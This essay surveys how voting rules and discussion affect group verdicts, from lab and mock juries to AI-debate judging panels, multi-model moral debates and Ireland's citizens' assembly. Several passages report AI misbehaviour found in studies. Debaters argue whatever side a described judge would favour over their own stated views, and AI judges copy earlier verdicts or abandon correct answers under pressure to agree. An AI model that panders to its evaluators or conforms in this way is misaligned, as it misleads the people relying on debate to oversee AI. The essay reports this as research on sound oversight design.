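The other missing feature is discussion. Coughlan added a straw poll, in which jurors report their clues before the binding vote. If jurors would all want the same verdict given the same evidence, they can report honestly and reach the right decision under any voting rule. If they are known to have different standards of proof, no voting rule guarantees that they will report honestly.

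In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) asked what happens when jurors don't know how much evidence the others need to convict. Their 2005 draft gives an example with three jurors. A cautious juror convicts only if all three clues point to guilt, while a tough juror convicts if at least one does. They disagree about how bad it is to convict an innocent person compared with letting a guilty one go, so they differ in values as well as information.

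Suppose a tough juror has an innocent clue. Under unanimity, her report can change the verdict only if both of the other jurors report guilty clues and at least one of them is cautious. In that case she wants a conviction, because two of the three clues are guilty, so she does better to lie and report a guilty clue too. Lying carries no risk, because if she concludes from the other reports that the defendant is innocent, she can still block the conviction.

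Under majority rule, a juror's lie can backfire. If both of her colleagues are tough jurors with innocent clues, her false report would lead them to convict someone whom all three would have acquitted had they known the truth, and she couldn't stop them. Whether she should lie depends on how likely the lie is to help or backfire. When clues are right 70% of the time, all the jurors do best to be honest if each colleague has between a 43% and a 57% chance of being cautious. When clues are right 90% of the time, that range widens to between 26% and 74%.

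Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved that the problem with unanimity is general. Under a unanimity rule, jurors will share everything they know only if they all know that they would always want the same verdict on the same evidence. Majority rule can support honest discussion without that knowledge if jurors are unsure of one another's values. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a discussion discourages them from sharing information.

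That conclusion counts against asking judges to state their main concerns before the closing speeches. But judges in an AI debate have much less to hide than jurors with private clues, because they have all read the same transcript. The result also depends on jurors being able to lie undetected. If they can support what they say with evidence the others can check, a unanimity rule encourages them to share information better than other rules do. Judges can offer such evidence by pointing to lines in the transcript.

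### Laboratory juries

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the strategic argument with groups of three and six. Each group had to guess whether the experimenters had chosen a jar of mostly red balls or one of mostly blue. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and its colour matched the jar's main colour 70% of the time. Everyone earned more if the group guessed correctly, so participants differed only in their information. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to choose the jar that stood for guilt. In some sessions, the groups took a straw poll before voting.

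Under unanimity without a straw poll, many participants did vote against their own clue. Those with an innocent clue voted to convict about 36% of the time in groups of three, close to the 31% the theory predicts, and about 48% of the time in groups of six, below the predicted 65%.

The theory did worse at predicting group decisions. Groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. A modest difference in how individual jurors vote can have a large effect on unanimous convictions, because all six jurors must vote to convict. If jurors with innocent clues vote to convict 48% of the time instead of 65%, and those with guilty clues always do, the chance that six jurors convict an innocent defendant falls from 18.6% to 6.5%. A few jurors with guilty clues who vote to acquit by mistake would lower that chance further.

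Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let groups of nine discuss freely instead of taking a single straw poll. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion. Some groups had members with the same interests, while others had members whose payoffs conflicted, so they could want different outcomes even after seeing every clue.

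Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different decisions, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion shrank these differences considerably and helped the groups use their information better under every rule. Participants usually reported their clues truthfully, and their statements predicted the group's choice well.

Discussion can make the choice of voting rule matter less. Suppose nine people discuss a question, settle on an answer and all vote for it. Under either majority rule, no single member can change the result by voting differently, so none has a reason to. The group could have reached the same answer through the same discussion under the other rule. Unanimity is the exception, because any member can still block the answer by voting against it.

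The verdict rule may still matter a lot even when judges talk first. Members of Goeree and Yariv's groups held different clues, and much of the benefit of talking came from pooling them. The five car-ban judges already share the relevant facts, so discussion could bring them together only if some judges changed their weights or agreed to vote for something they didn't prefer. The conflict in the experiment was also about money, and a participant who gives up a few dollars for the group may be much less willing to give up a conviction about fairness.

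Goodwill may not fully explain why people in these experiments were honest. Le Quement and Marcin (2020), in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, tested whether concern for others or limits on people's reasoning explained how they communicate when their preferences differ. Their results fit a model in which some people reason more strategically than others. If that is right, experienced judges might be less candid than newcomers, because they have had time to learn when a false report benefits them.

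In later experiments that charged participants for communicating, the differences between rules returned, and people kept talking a lot only when the rule required consensus. Paid raters who want to finish a batch of debates have a similar reason to talk less, even if nobody charges them for each message.

### Mock juries

Mock juries hear something closer to a real trial than the coloured balls used as evidence in laboratory juries, and they have to argue about what it means. In the best-known mock-jury experiment, described in *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial to 69 juries of twelve, recruited from jury pools in Massachusetts. A third of the juries had to be unanimous, a third needed ten votes and a third needed eight.

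Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for about 138 minutes on average, compared with 103 minutes for those that needed ten votes and 75 minutes for those that needed eight. The unanimous juries more often began by reviewing the evidence and voted later, while juries under the majority rules tended to vote sooner and then argue for particular verdicts. Small factions participated less in the discussion when the majority didn't need their votes. Jurors under the majority rules rated their deliberations as less thorough.

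The three rules produced broadly similar distributions of verdicts and differed mostly in how the juries reached them, although unanimity left more juries deadlocked. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) had reported the same pattern in real courts, where about 5.6% of criminal juries hung when the law required unanimity and about 3.1% when it allowed majority verdicts. Deadlock was therefore uncommon even under unanimity, but it might be more common on a panel whose judges were deliberately chosen to disagree, since courts choose jurors for their impartiality.

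All the jurors in Hastie and colleagues' experiment saw the same trial, which makes the experiment more like an AI debate than the ones with jars. The jurors differed mainly in their beliefs about what happened and which legal category it fitted, although some may also have wanted stronger proof than others before convicting. When people differ in their beliefs, an extra hour of discussion can help, because someone may remember testimony the rest have forgotten.

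In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues explain theoretically why voting rules that slow a decision can make it more accurate. In their model, a committee keeps gathering information until enough members vote for one option. Stricter voting rules and more varied preferences both lengthen the process and improve the decision. Majority rule is more vulnerable to impatience, because a bare majority that wants to finish can end the discussion.

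Neither finding implies that an extra hour would help the car-ban judges find the right weight for freedom. It might still ensure that the others listen to Judge 5's concern about poorer commuters before they outvote her. In the mock juries, members of small factions spoke up more when the majority needed their votes. Whether that is worth the time depends on how many verdicts the designer needs. Giving five judges the extra 63 minutes that separated the strictest rule from the loosest would add five and a quarter hours of human work to each debate. A council could easily spare that for one decision, but a developer training a system on a thousand debates would need 5,250 more hours.

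### Groups whose members want different things

In *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015) had groups decide how much money to return to someone who had given them some and, in a separate task, choose between lotteries. Neither task had a correct answer, since people differ in how generous they are and how much risk they like, so the groups could not settle their differences by pooling information. The experimenters recorded individual choices first and then let groups of five talk without restriction.

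The median member significantly influenced what the group chose. Other members had some influence too, especially those whose preferences were close to the median. The median voter theorem would predict roughly this result, although the groups talked rather than voting on one amount after another. The result suggests that the judges setting the daily car charge would probably settle near their median of 8 euros after a discussion. The first task tests a fairly mild difference in values, because deciding how much money to return raises a question of fairness.

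Joaquin Navajas and colleagues used harder moral questions in "Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates" (2019). At live events in two countries, 3,288 people in the first study and 582 in the second read scenarios about controversial acts. Each person privately rated how acceptable the act was and how confident they felt. Participants then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. Everyone in a group had read the same scenario, so this experiment is much closer to the car-ban panel than the jury experiments are.

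Groups were more likely to agree when the members with extreme ratings felt unsure of them and another member was confident in a moderate rating. Navajas and colleagues use the term "confident grays" for people who are sure that an issue has two sides, as opposed to those who give a middling rating because they haven't made up their minds. The researchers found that confident grays had the most influence on the group's rating, and think they act as mediators.

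A designer might therefore want such a person on every panel, but there are two difficulties. First, the groups were choosing a number, so people who wanted 2 and 8 could settle on 5, but the car-ban judges can only adopt or reject the proposal. A mediator might help more if the panel could amend it, for instance by adding the free bus passes. Second, choosing confident moderates gives their values extra influence, on top of what majority rule already gives a judge like Judge 2.

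*The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* compares the ratings that people gave privately before and after discussing moral dilemmas as a group. The ratings within a group varied significantly less afterwards, and the effect was large by the usual statistical standards. Discussion had apparently changed what people were willing to say in private as well as what they agreed to in front of the others, so a group's shared rating seems to be more than a polite compromise that nobody believes in.

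Evidence that discussion makes ratings converge doesn't show where they converge, which can decide the verdict on a close question. Suppose discussion moves every car-ban judge's score the same fraction of the way towards the panel's average of −0.5. Judge 2, who starts at 0.4, turns against the ban once she has moved more than four-ninths of the way. The variance of the scores has fallen by 69% at that point. The panel then rejects the ban by majority vote, as it would have if it had averaged the scores at the start. If the judges move towards the median score of 0.4 instead, none of the ban's supporters changes sides, and its opponents may eventually come to support it. Ambrus and colleagues' results are evidence for convergence towards the median, but their groups weren't discussing moral convictions as strong as Judge 4's.

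### Like-minded groups

The discussions described so far mostly brought people closer to the middle. But when the members of a group already lean the same way, discussion often makes them more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, a paper on a group-decision experiment about soil removed from Fukushima, distinguishes group polarization from opinion homogenization, a fall in the variety of views within a group. The two can happen together. If five people rate a proposal 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of ten before they talk and all rate it 9 afterwards, they have become both more alike and more extreme.

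David Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie observed both in a Colorado experiment, which they report in "What Happened on Deliberation Day?" (2007). They recruited about sixty people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, and placed them in ten groups, usually of six. Each group came from one city. The groups discussed an international climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

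The liberal groups became more liberal on all three questions and the conservative groups more conservative. On the climate treaty, for example, the Colorado Springs participants went from roughly neutral to opposed. Opinions within most groups also became more uniform, so the views of participants from the two cities ended up further apart than they started.

These participants differed in both values and beliefs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Someone may oppose a climate treaty because she doubts that it would work or because she cares more about its costs. One common explanation of polarization is that members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. An AI debate should weaken this effect, because it gives every judge strong arguments for both sides. Another explanation is that people want a group's approval and so move in the direction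 it seems to favour, which a balanced transcript does little to prevent.

A group can look like-minded even when its members have different reasons. In *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, participants rated proposed solutions to ten moral dilemmas from 1 to 8. A group counted as homogeneous on a dilemma if all its members rated the solution 4 or below, or all rated it 5 or above. By this test, Judges 1, 2 and 3 would be homogeneous on the car ban, although they would split over the weekend ban and the charge on older cars. No experiment described here shows whether people who agree on a verdict for different reasons polarize as much as people who also share their reasons.

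If a panel already agrees on a yes-or-no question, its verdict stays the same when its members' opinions become more extreme. More extreme opinions would matter if the panel were setting a daily charge for cars, or if it averaged its scores with those of other panels. They would also matter if the same judges decided a long series of debates, because the judges might bring their stronger opinions to the next one.

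Drawing judges at random doesn't prevent lopsided panels. If 60% of the pool supports the ban, about 9% of five-judge panels will be unanimous before anyone speaks, and another 34% will have a single dissenter. A designer who wants discussion can reserve places for people with different values. She should also have the judges vote privately both before and after they talk. Comparing the votes would show whether the discussion had changed the verdict, and she could ask the judges who switched whether they had noticed a mistake, weighed the considerations differently or simply given way.

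## Experiments with several judges in AI debates

The judges in an AI debate read arguments by two systems that know more than the judges do and are trying to win, so their position differs somewhat from that of a jury or a discussion group. Most experiments on such debates have used a single judge. A 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also tested panels, with 507 people and more than 75,000 judgments by AI models.

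### How the 2026 study worked

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Each participant first gave her general belief about a topic, for instance whether anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. She then chose between two narrower statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into them but lost interest when they looked unworkable. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement.

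In each part of the study, roughly half the participants started with the mistaken general belief. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one of the narrower statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Afterwards the participants chose again and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

Among people who judged alone, those who started with the mistaken belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, and those who started with the correct belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. The improvement was statistically significant across both groups combined, but each group was too small for its own change to be significant. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is within chance variation, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

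### Voting and discussion among people

When Carro and colleagues took the majority vote in panels of three judges, 43.1% of the panels were right before the debate and 62.5% were right afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

The researchers formed those panels afterwards from people who had read the same debate in different parts of the study, so the panels never met. The percentages are of the 72 panels, not the 216 people in them. After the debate, simple voting gave the right answer in 45 panels and confidence-weighted voting in 47. A difference of two panels is too small to show that weighting votes by confidence is better.

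Majority voting magnifies changes in individual accuracy, which also explains the improvement from voting. After reading a debate, 43 of the 216 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 15 moved the other way, a net gain of 13 percentage points. If three independent judges are each right about half the time, each extra point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the majority's accuracy. The expected gain for the panels was therefore about 19.5 points, and the actual gain was 19.4.

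In one part of the study, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in text chats of two to four participants. The chats lasted three to ten minutes, and a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Some of these people are also among the 216, who include them for the answers they gave before the chats. The share who were right went from 63.0% before the chats to 62.2% afterwards, because six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71, so discussion had much the same effect as the single adviser.

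The discussion result shows that talking can make judges more confident without making them more accurate, so a designer shouldn't treat rising confidence as a sign that a discussion went well. It doesn't show that people should vote instead of talking. Accuracy was measured by panel for voting and by individual for discussion, and the people in the chats were already right slightly more often than the voting panels before they talked. A ten-minute chat between strangers is also a weak test of deliberation.

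In another part of the study, 105 people each joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

The members' starting beliefs affected a panel's answer more than the debate did. After the debate, panels in which most members had started with the correct general belief were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for panels in which most had started with the mistaken one. That gap is more than twice as large as the improvement from the debate.

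### Panels of AI judges

AI models already have most of the facts in these questions, so the researchers created disagreement by assigning each AI judge a general belief. In the uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the beliefs split two to one or four to three. For the mixed panels, the researchers drew judges at random from five models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also gave each of these judges a demographic description covering race, religion, gender, disability and political party.

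After reading a debate, the judges discussed it over three rounds. The table shows how often they were right before and after they talked.

| AI panel | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three uniform judges, agreement required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three uniform judges, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven uniform judges, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges, free to disagree | 59.5% | 63.1% |
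| Seven mixed judges, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first row counts panels and the others count individual judges. Only the changes in the first and last rows are statistically significant.

The uniform panels were right close to 50% of the time because, in half of the panels, the researchers had given most of the judges the mistaken belief. When three uniform judges voted without talking, panels with a correct majority were right 95.5% of the time, and panels with a mistaken majority were right 12.1% of the time. Copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, and the difference in accuracy between seven uniform judges (56.3%) and three (53.8%) could be due to chance.

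Requiring the judges to agree did the most harm. Under that rule, 53.8% of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. When judges were free to disagree, 25.1% of the minority and 8.2% of the majority changed theirs.

Part of the fall in accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% may come from how Carro and colleagues scored deadlock. They counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 of the 386 panels. During discussion, 24 panels went from a correct majority to a wrong result, so deadlock could account for as many as two-thirds of them. A designer who sent deadlocked debates to a new panel might see a much smaller loss. But the scoring of deadlock doesn't explain the switching rates, which are based on individual judges who changed their answers.

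Discussion helped the mixed panels, especially those with seven judges. In uniform panels of seven, minority judges who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This gives some support to the theoretical case for diverse juries, but it doesn't show what kind of diversity helps, because the mixed judges differed in both their underlying models and their demographic descriptions. Mixed panels were also more accurate than uniform ones before they read anything. The researchers tested forced consensus and voting only in uniform panels, so the study doesn't show whether mixed judges would resist pressure to agree.

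### What could carry over to judges with different values

Every question in the study had a true answer, and the judges disagreed because some of them held mistaken beliefs about the world. The car-ban judges disagree only about values, so the accuracy gains from voting, debate and diverse panels can't apply to their disagreement. At most, those gains show that a panel might settle the facts more reliably before its members turn to values.

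Weighting votes by confidence doesn't carry over to questions of value either. It made sense on factual questions, where about 61% of people who had read a debate were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. But if Judge 4 is certain that freedom matters most, her certainty shows how strongly she holds the view, not how likely it is to be correct. Weighting her vote by it would be a form of averaging and would give every judge the same reason to exaggerate. Even on factual questions, the method suits people better than AI models. An AI judge's confidence rose by about 10 points when its answer matched the belief the researchers had given it, but by only 3.5 points when its answer was true.

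Conformity is a better candidate, because the researchers measured it by counting the judges who changed sides. Suppose three AI judges have the weights of Judges 1, 2 and 4 and must be unanimous to adopt the ban. This rule is supposed to let the judge with Judge 4's weights block it. If that judge gave way as often as the minority judges did in the forced-consensus panels, the ban would pass about half the time. Training would then reward the winning debater for a unanimous verdict, and the reward would not show that one judge had given in.

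There is good reason to expect judges to conform less about values than about facts. If two colleagues have read the same evidence as you and reached a different answer about supersonic flight, their disagreement is evidence that you made a mistake, and you might sensibly switch. If they disagree with you because they care less about freedom of movement, that isn't evidence of a mistake. But this is how a sensible judge would reason, and an AI model that has learned to be agreeable may not distinguish between the two cases.

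Experiments can get closer to values by using facts that people care about more. *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, by Rahman and colleagues, used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with human judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. It also tested AI judges with personas that mirrored those people. According to Carro and colleagues, the AI judges with personas were more accurate than both the human judges and the AI judges without personas. Debate also helped more than a single adviser did. The judges assessed only factual claims that reliable sources could settle, so the experiment shows that debate can help people with partisan beliefs assess facts. It did not test disagreements about values, which are common in arguments about the pandemic. For example, two people can agree on how well masks work and disagree on whether a government should require them.

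### How turn order changes moral verdicts

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) provides better evidence on conformity about values. The study used 1,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, selecting those that had divided commenters most. For each post, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to blame the writer, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

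The models argued and gave the verdicts themselves, so they resemble a panel in discussion more than a pair of debaters. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's answers and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. The instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change it just to agree.

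When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% and Gemini in 41.2%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was much more easily swayed. It and Claude agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

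Sachdeva and van Nuenen also fitted a statistical model that separates a model's own tendencies from its response to other models' verdicts. For GPT-4.1, each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds of choosing that verdict were multiplied by 9.2. One such earlier verdict would raise a 50% probability to 90%. For Gemini the multiplier was 5.2, which would raise the probability from 50% to 84%. Claude's multiplier was 1.03, so earlier verdicts made almost no difference to its choice. DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model that they tested separately, was slightly less likely to choose a verdict that another model had already given.

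These disputes had no answer key, so conformity isn't limited to factual questions. A designer who uses AI judges should collect each judge's verdict before that judge sees any of the others, because otherwise the order of speaking can decide the case. If the first judge holds the minority view, taking turns might even reverse a majority, and the same panel could reach a different verdict on another day.

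The study also examined whether models that came to agree on a verdict cited more similar values. Another model labelled up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to autonomy and honest communication, while its partners appealed more often to constructive dialogue and empathy. In simultaneous debates that began in disagreement, the overlap between the two models' stated values rose by 30% to 60% when they ended in agreement and by 6% to 17% when they never agreed. Models that changed their verdicts often took up values that their partner had mentioned first.

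The models' stated values would converge even if the models had not persuaded one another about what matters, because a model that changes its verdict has to write a new explanation, and the easiest one to write is the one it has just read. To distinguish persuasion from copying, someone would have to give the models a new dilemma afterwards and check whether they still applied the values they had adopted.

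The results come from models that companies have since replaced, and each experiment ran only once. Instructions can also change the models' behaviour. When told to value agreement as much as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often, since some of them moved from one disagreement to another.

### Simulated jurors with assigned ideologies

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had AI jurors with different political outlooks judge the same criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the 500 cases, and a practising lawyer checked that each was arguable. In one, a woman stabs her partner during a fight after weeks of threats, and the jurors must decide which crime, if any, she is guilty of. Twenty AI models played the jurors, using twelve profiles that ranged from strongly conservative (−5) to strongly liberal (+5). They judged the cases with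 and without a statement from the defendant and produced 432,000 decisions.

An expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crime. Across the models, conservative jurors gave more severe verdicts than neutral ones, and neutral jurors gave more severe verdicts than liberal ones. The defendant's statement left between 68% and 86% of decisions unchanged, depending on the model. In 15 of the 20 models, the verdicts that did change became more severe on average, sometimes because the juror took an expression of remorse as an admission of guilt.

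A juror's reaction also depended on who was speaking. Wu scored each defendant's background by whether it was likely to win sympathy from conservatives or liberals, and multiplied that score by the juror's own score. Statements tended to reduce severity more when the two matched. For most models, this match had a larger effect than how emotional or remorseful the statement was. An AI debater facing a panel with assigned outlooks might therefore gain more by sounding like the pivotal judge than by finding a better argument. However, the study had a defendant pleading a case, not two debaters answering each other.

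These jurors resemble the car-ban panel more than judges with mistaken beliefs about quantum computers do, because they read the same case file. But ideology mixes values with beliefs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A conservative juror may convict because she cares more about punishing violence or because she finds the defendant's story less believable. Some profiles also nearly state the expected verdict. One describes a young woman who has attended Black Lives Matter protests, has a political leaning of +3, and is likely to emphasise defendants' rights. A model that reads this and acquits may be following a stereotype instead of weighing the case.

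Wu also had each juror decide alone, without the discussion a real jury uses to reach a common verdict. The results therefore show that assigned outlooks can divide a panel, but not how any verdict rule would deal with the disagreement.

### Debaters who know the judge's outlook

If judges' outlooks affect verdicts, debaters have a reason to learn those outlooks. Carro and colleagues (2025) tested what AI debaters do with that information in debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked four models for their own view of each question five times, then again in different words, and kept only the questions that all four answered consistently. They then described the judge to each model as someone likely to disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might be told that the judge was a vindictive person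 who approved of vigilante justice.

The models tended to choose the side the judge would like over the one they had said they believed. The description of the judge was fictitious, since the real judge had no persona, so the result shows how debaters behave when they think they know a judge's values, not how a judge with those values would decide. It still supports the worry about letting debaters choose their own answers before a panel they know well. Both may defend whatever the median judge prefers, and the panel then never hears the case for the other side.

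Choosing the judge's side also had a drawback, because the models won more often when they defended positions they had held beforehand. However, when another AI model compared their arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against the debaters' own views as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The qualities that earn an argument a high rating may not be the ones that win a debate, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace verdicts with ratings of argument quality.

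The order of the arguments also mattered. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. In the 2026 study the debaters wrote simultaneously, and some small AI judges favoured whichever argument came first on the page. Llama 3.1 8B, with no belief assigned to it, was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. If every judge on a panel is a copy of such a model, the order of the arguments can decide the verdict, however many judges there are. When debaters write simultaneously, a designer can show half the panel the arguments in the opposite order.

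### Changing the weights directly

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, come closest to varying a judge's value weights. In their system, AI debaters challenge one another's positions and an AI adjudicator rules on each exchange. It scores the challenger and the defender separately on logic and on ethics, from 0 to 1, and combines the scores:

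total = (logic weight × logic score) + (ethics weight × ethics score)

The weights sum to 1, as they do for the car-ban judges. The side with the higher total wins the exchange if the gap reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the exchange stays unresolved.

Suppose a challenger scores 0.9 on logic and 0.5 on ethics, a defender scores 0.4 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.1. If only logic counts, the challenger wins by 0.9 to 0.4. With equal weights, the challenger still wins, by 0.70 to 0.55. If only ethics counts, the defender wins the same debate by 0.7 to 0.5.

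The experiment showed the same pattern. Two debaters argued about whether free will exists, one as an empiricist who trusts observation and the other as a believer in the supernatural. The researchers ran ten five-round debates under each of three settings: logic alone, logic with duty-based ethics, and duty-based ethics alone. The empiricist did better under the first two settings, but the supernaturalist did better under ethics alone, despite making similar arguments.

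That clearly shows that a judge's weights can decide a debate. But it covers only one topic, and it uses one judge at a time, so it involves no verdict rule. Logic and ethics also differ from health and freedom as a pair, because someone who ignores logic is judging badly, while someone who gives freedom a weight of 0.7 may be judging well. Different weights also led to different arguments later in the debates, because each time the adjudicator upheld a challenge, the defender had to weaken its position before the next round. To test a panel, a researcher would want all the judges to read the same finished transcript.

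### An experiment that would test the car-ban panel

None of these experiments compares verdict rules for several judges who are given the same settled facts but different value weights. Carro and colleagues plan a separate paper on subjective questions, with measures such as bias and fairness. The main components of a suitable experiment already exist.

A researcher could start by measuring, a week or so before the debate, how much weight each participant gives to health, freedom and the burden on poorer commuters. Each participant would divide 100 points among the three, and then choose between several pairs of made-up policies. If her points didn't predict her choices, they wouldn't describe her values, and the researcher would have to find a better description before going further.

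Next, participants would read a debate in which both sides accept a short list of effects and argue only about what the city should do. A quiz would check that each judge accepted the list, because a judge who privately doubted the health figures would otherwise seem to care little about health. The researcher would then form panels of five, each with three judges whose weights favour the ban and two whose weights oppose it, and randomly assign the panels to decide by majority vote, averaging or unanimity, with or without discussion.

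The most useful comparison would be with panels that split three to two over facts, where all five judges have similar weights but two have seen a weaker estimate of the health benefit. If minority judges gave way equally often in both kinds of panel, their conformity would have little to do with evidence, and the 53.8% from the AI panels would be a fair warning about disagreements over values. If minority judges gave way much less often over values, a unanimity rule would protect them better than the AI results suggest.

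Such a test would need more people than the 2026 study had. A researcher would need about 150 minority judges of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 40% of them giving way, at the usual 5% significance level. With two minority judges on each five-person panel, that means 75 panels and 375 people on each side of the comparison, or 750 people altogether. The number would be higher still because members of a panel influence each other, and each further verdict rule would add several hundred people.

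The researcher couldn't count right answers, because there would be none, so she would need other measures. She could ask each judge for a private verdict after the panel had finished, which would show who had conformed only in public. She could measure everyone's weights again a week later to see whether their values had changed. She could also tell half the debaters which verdict rule the panel would use, and count how much of each speech dealt with poorer commuters. Theory predicts that debaters facing a majority vote would give that subject less space than debaters facing a unanimity rule.

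AI judges would make all this much cheaper, since a researcher could write the weights into their instructions. She would have to check that the judges applied them. In the 2026 study, AI judges told to hold a mistaken general belief chose the matching narrower statement only 83% of the time before they read a debate, and following three numerical weights is probably harder. This is easy to check, because the weights and the agreed effects determine what each judge's verdict should be. Even if the judges passed, the experiment would show only how well AI judges keep to weights they were given. People who have cared about freedom of movement for most of their lives might be much harder to sway.

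## What citizens' assemblies show about deciding with divided values

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, to study one public question and vote on recommendations. Governments have used assemblies for divisive questions such as abortion and assisted dying. Members hear the same evidence, but many still disagree at the end because, like the car-ban judges, they care about different things.

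### How an assembly works

Organisers invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. Members question experts and campaigners, and talk in small groups with a facilitator who tries to give everyone a turn. They then draft proposals, vote on them and publish a report.

| Step in an assembly | Nearest equivalent in an AI debate |
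|---|---|
| Selection by lot | Drawing judges from a pool |
| Hearings with experts and opposing advocates | The debate |
| Fact-checking | Establishing the settled facts |
| Small-group discussion | Deliberation among the judges |
| Drafting proposals | None, because the debaters or the designer choose the answers |
| Ballot | The verdict |
| Published report | None, because training uses only the verdict |

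The hearings are the part of a citizens' assembly most like an AI debate. At the French convention on the end of life, Jonathan Denis, whose association campaigns for assisted dying, debated Claire Fourcade of the French palliative care society. Fact-checkers attended every session to answer factual questions quickly, according to the final report from CESE, the advisory council that ran the convention. But unlike judges in an AI debate, who depend on what two debaters choose to tell them, members heard from nearly 70 people in all, including doctors, officials and religious leaders, and could ask for more experts.

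### Ireland's ballots on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It recognised the unborn's right to life as equal to the mother's (Carolan 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*) and ruled out almost all abortions. Parliament later asked an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, to consider changing it.

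The members met for five weekends. At the last one, in April 2017, they followed the agenda (Citizens' Assembly, 2017) by agreeing on the issues for the ballot, then on its exact wording, before they voted. The University Times (2017) reported that several amendments to the ballot's wording and structure delayed the vote. According to Hot Press, 88 ordinary members voted in the secret ballot.

| Question | Result |
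|---|---|
| Keep the Eighth Amendment in full? | 87% no |
| Delete it, or amend or replace it? | 56% amend or replace |
| What should the new text do? | 57% leave the matter to parliament |
| Should abortion be lawful without restriction as to reasons? | 64% yes |

SPUC's *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland* gives the 87% figure, even though SPUC opposed the result. TheJournal.ie reported the 57% figure. The losing option in that ballot was a new constitutional provision that would itself deal with abortion and the rights of the woman and the unborn.

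Voting in stages gave people who lost one ballot a say in the next. The 44% who wanted to delete the amendment could still vote to leave the matter to parliament, which was probably close to what they wanted. But the order of votes can decide the outcome when majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Members did not rank all three possibilities, so nobody can tell whether a different order would have changed the result.

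The last ballot asked about different reasons for an abortion separately and let members set a time limit for each. International Business Times' *Citizen's Assembly votes overwhelmingly to liberalise Ireland's abortion laws* reports 72% support for abortion on socio-economic grounds and 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons. A single yes-or-no question would have hidden that some members accepted one but not the other. Laffoy also promised that her report would take account of the losing views.

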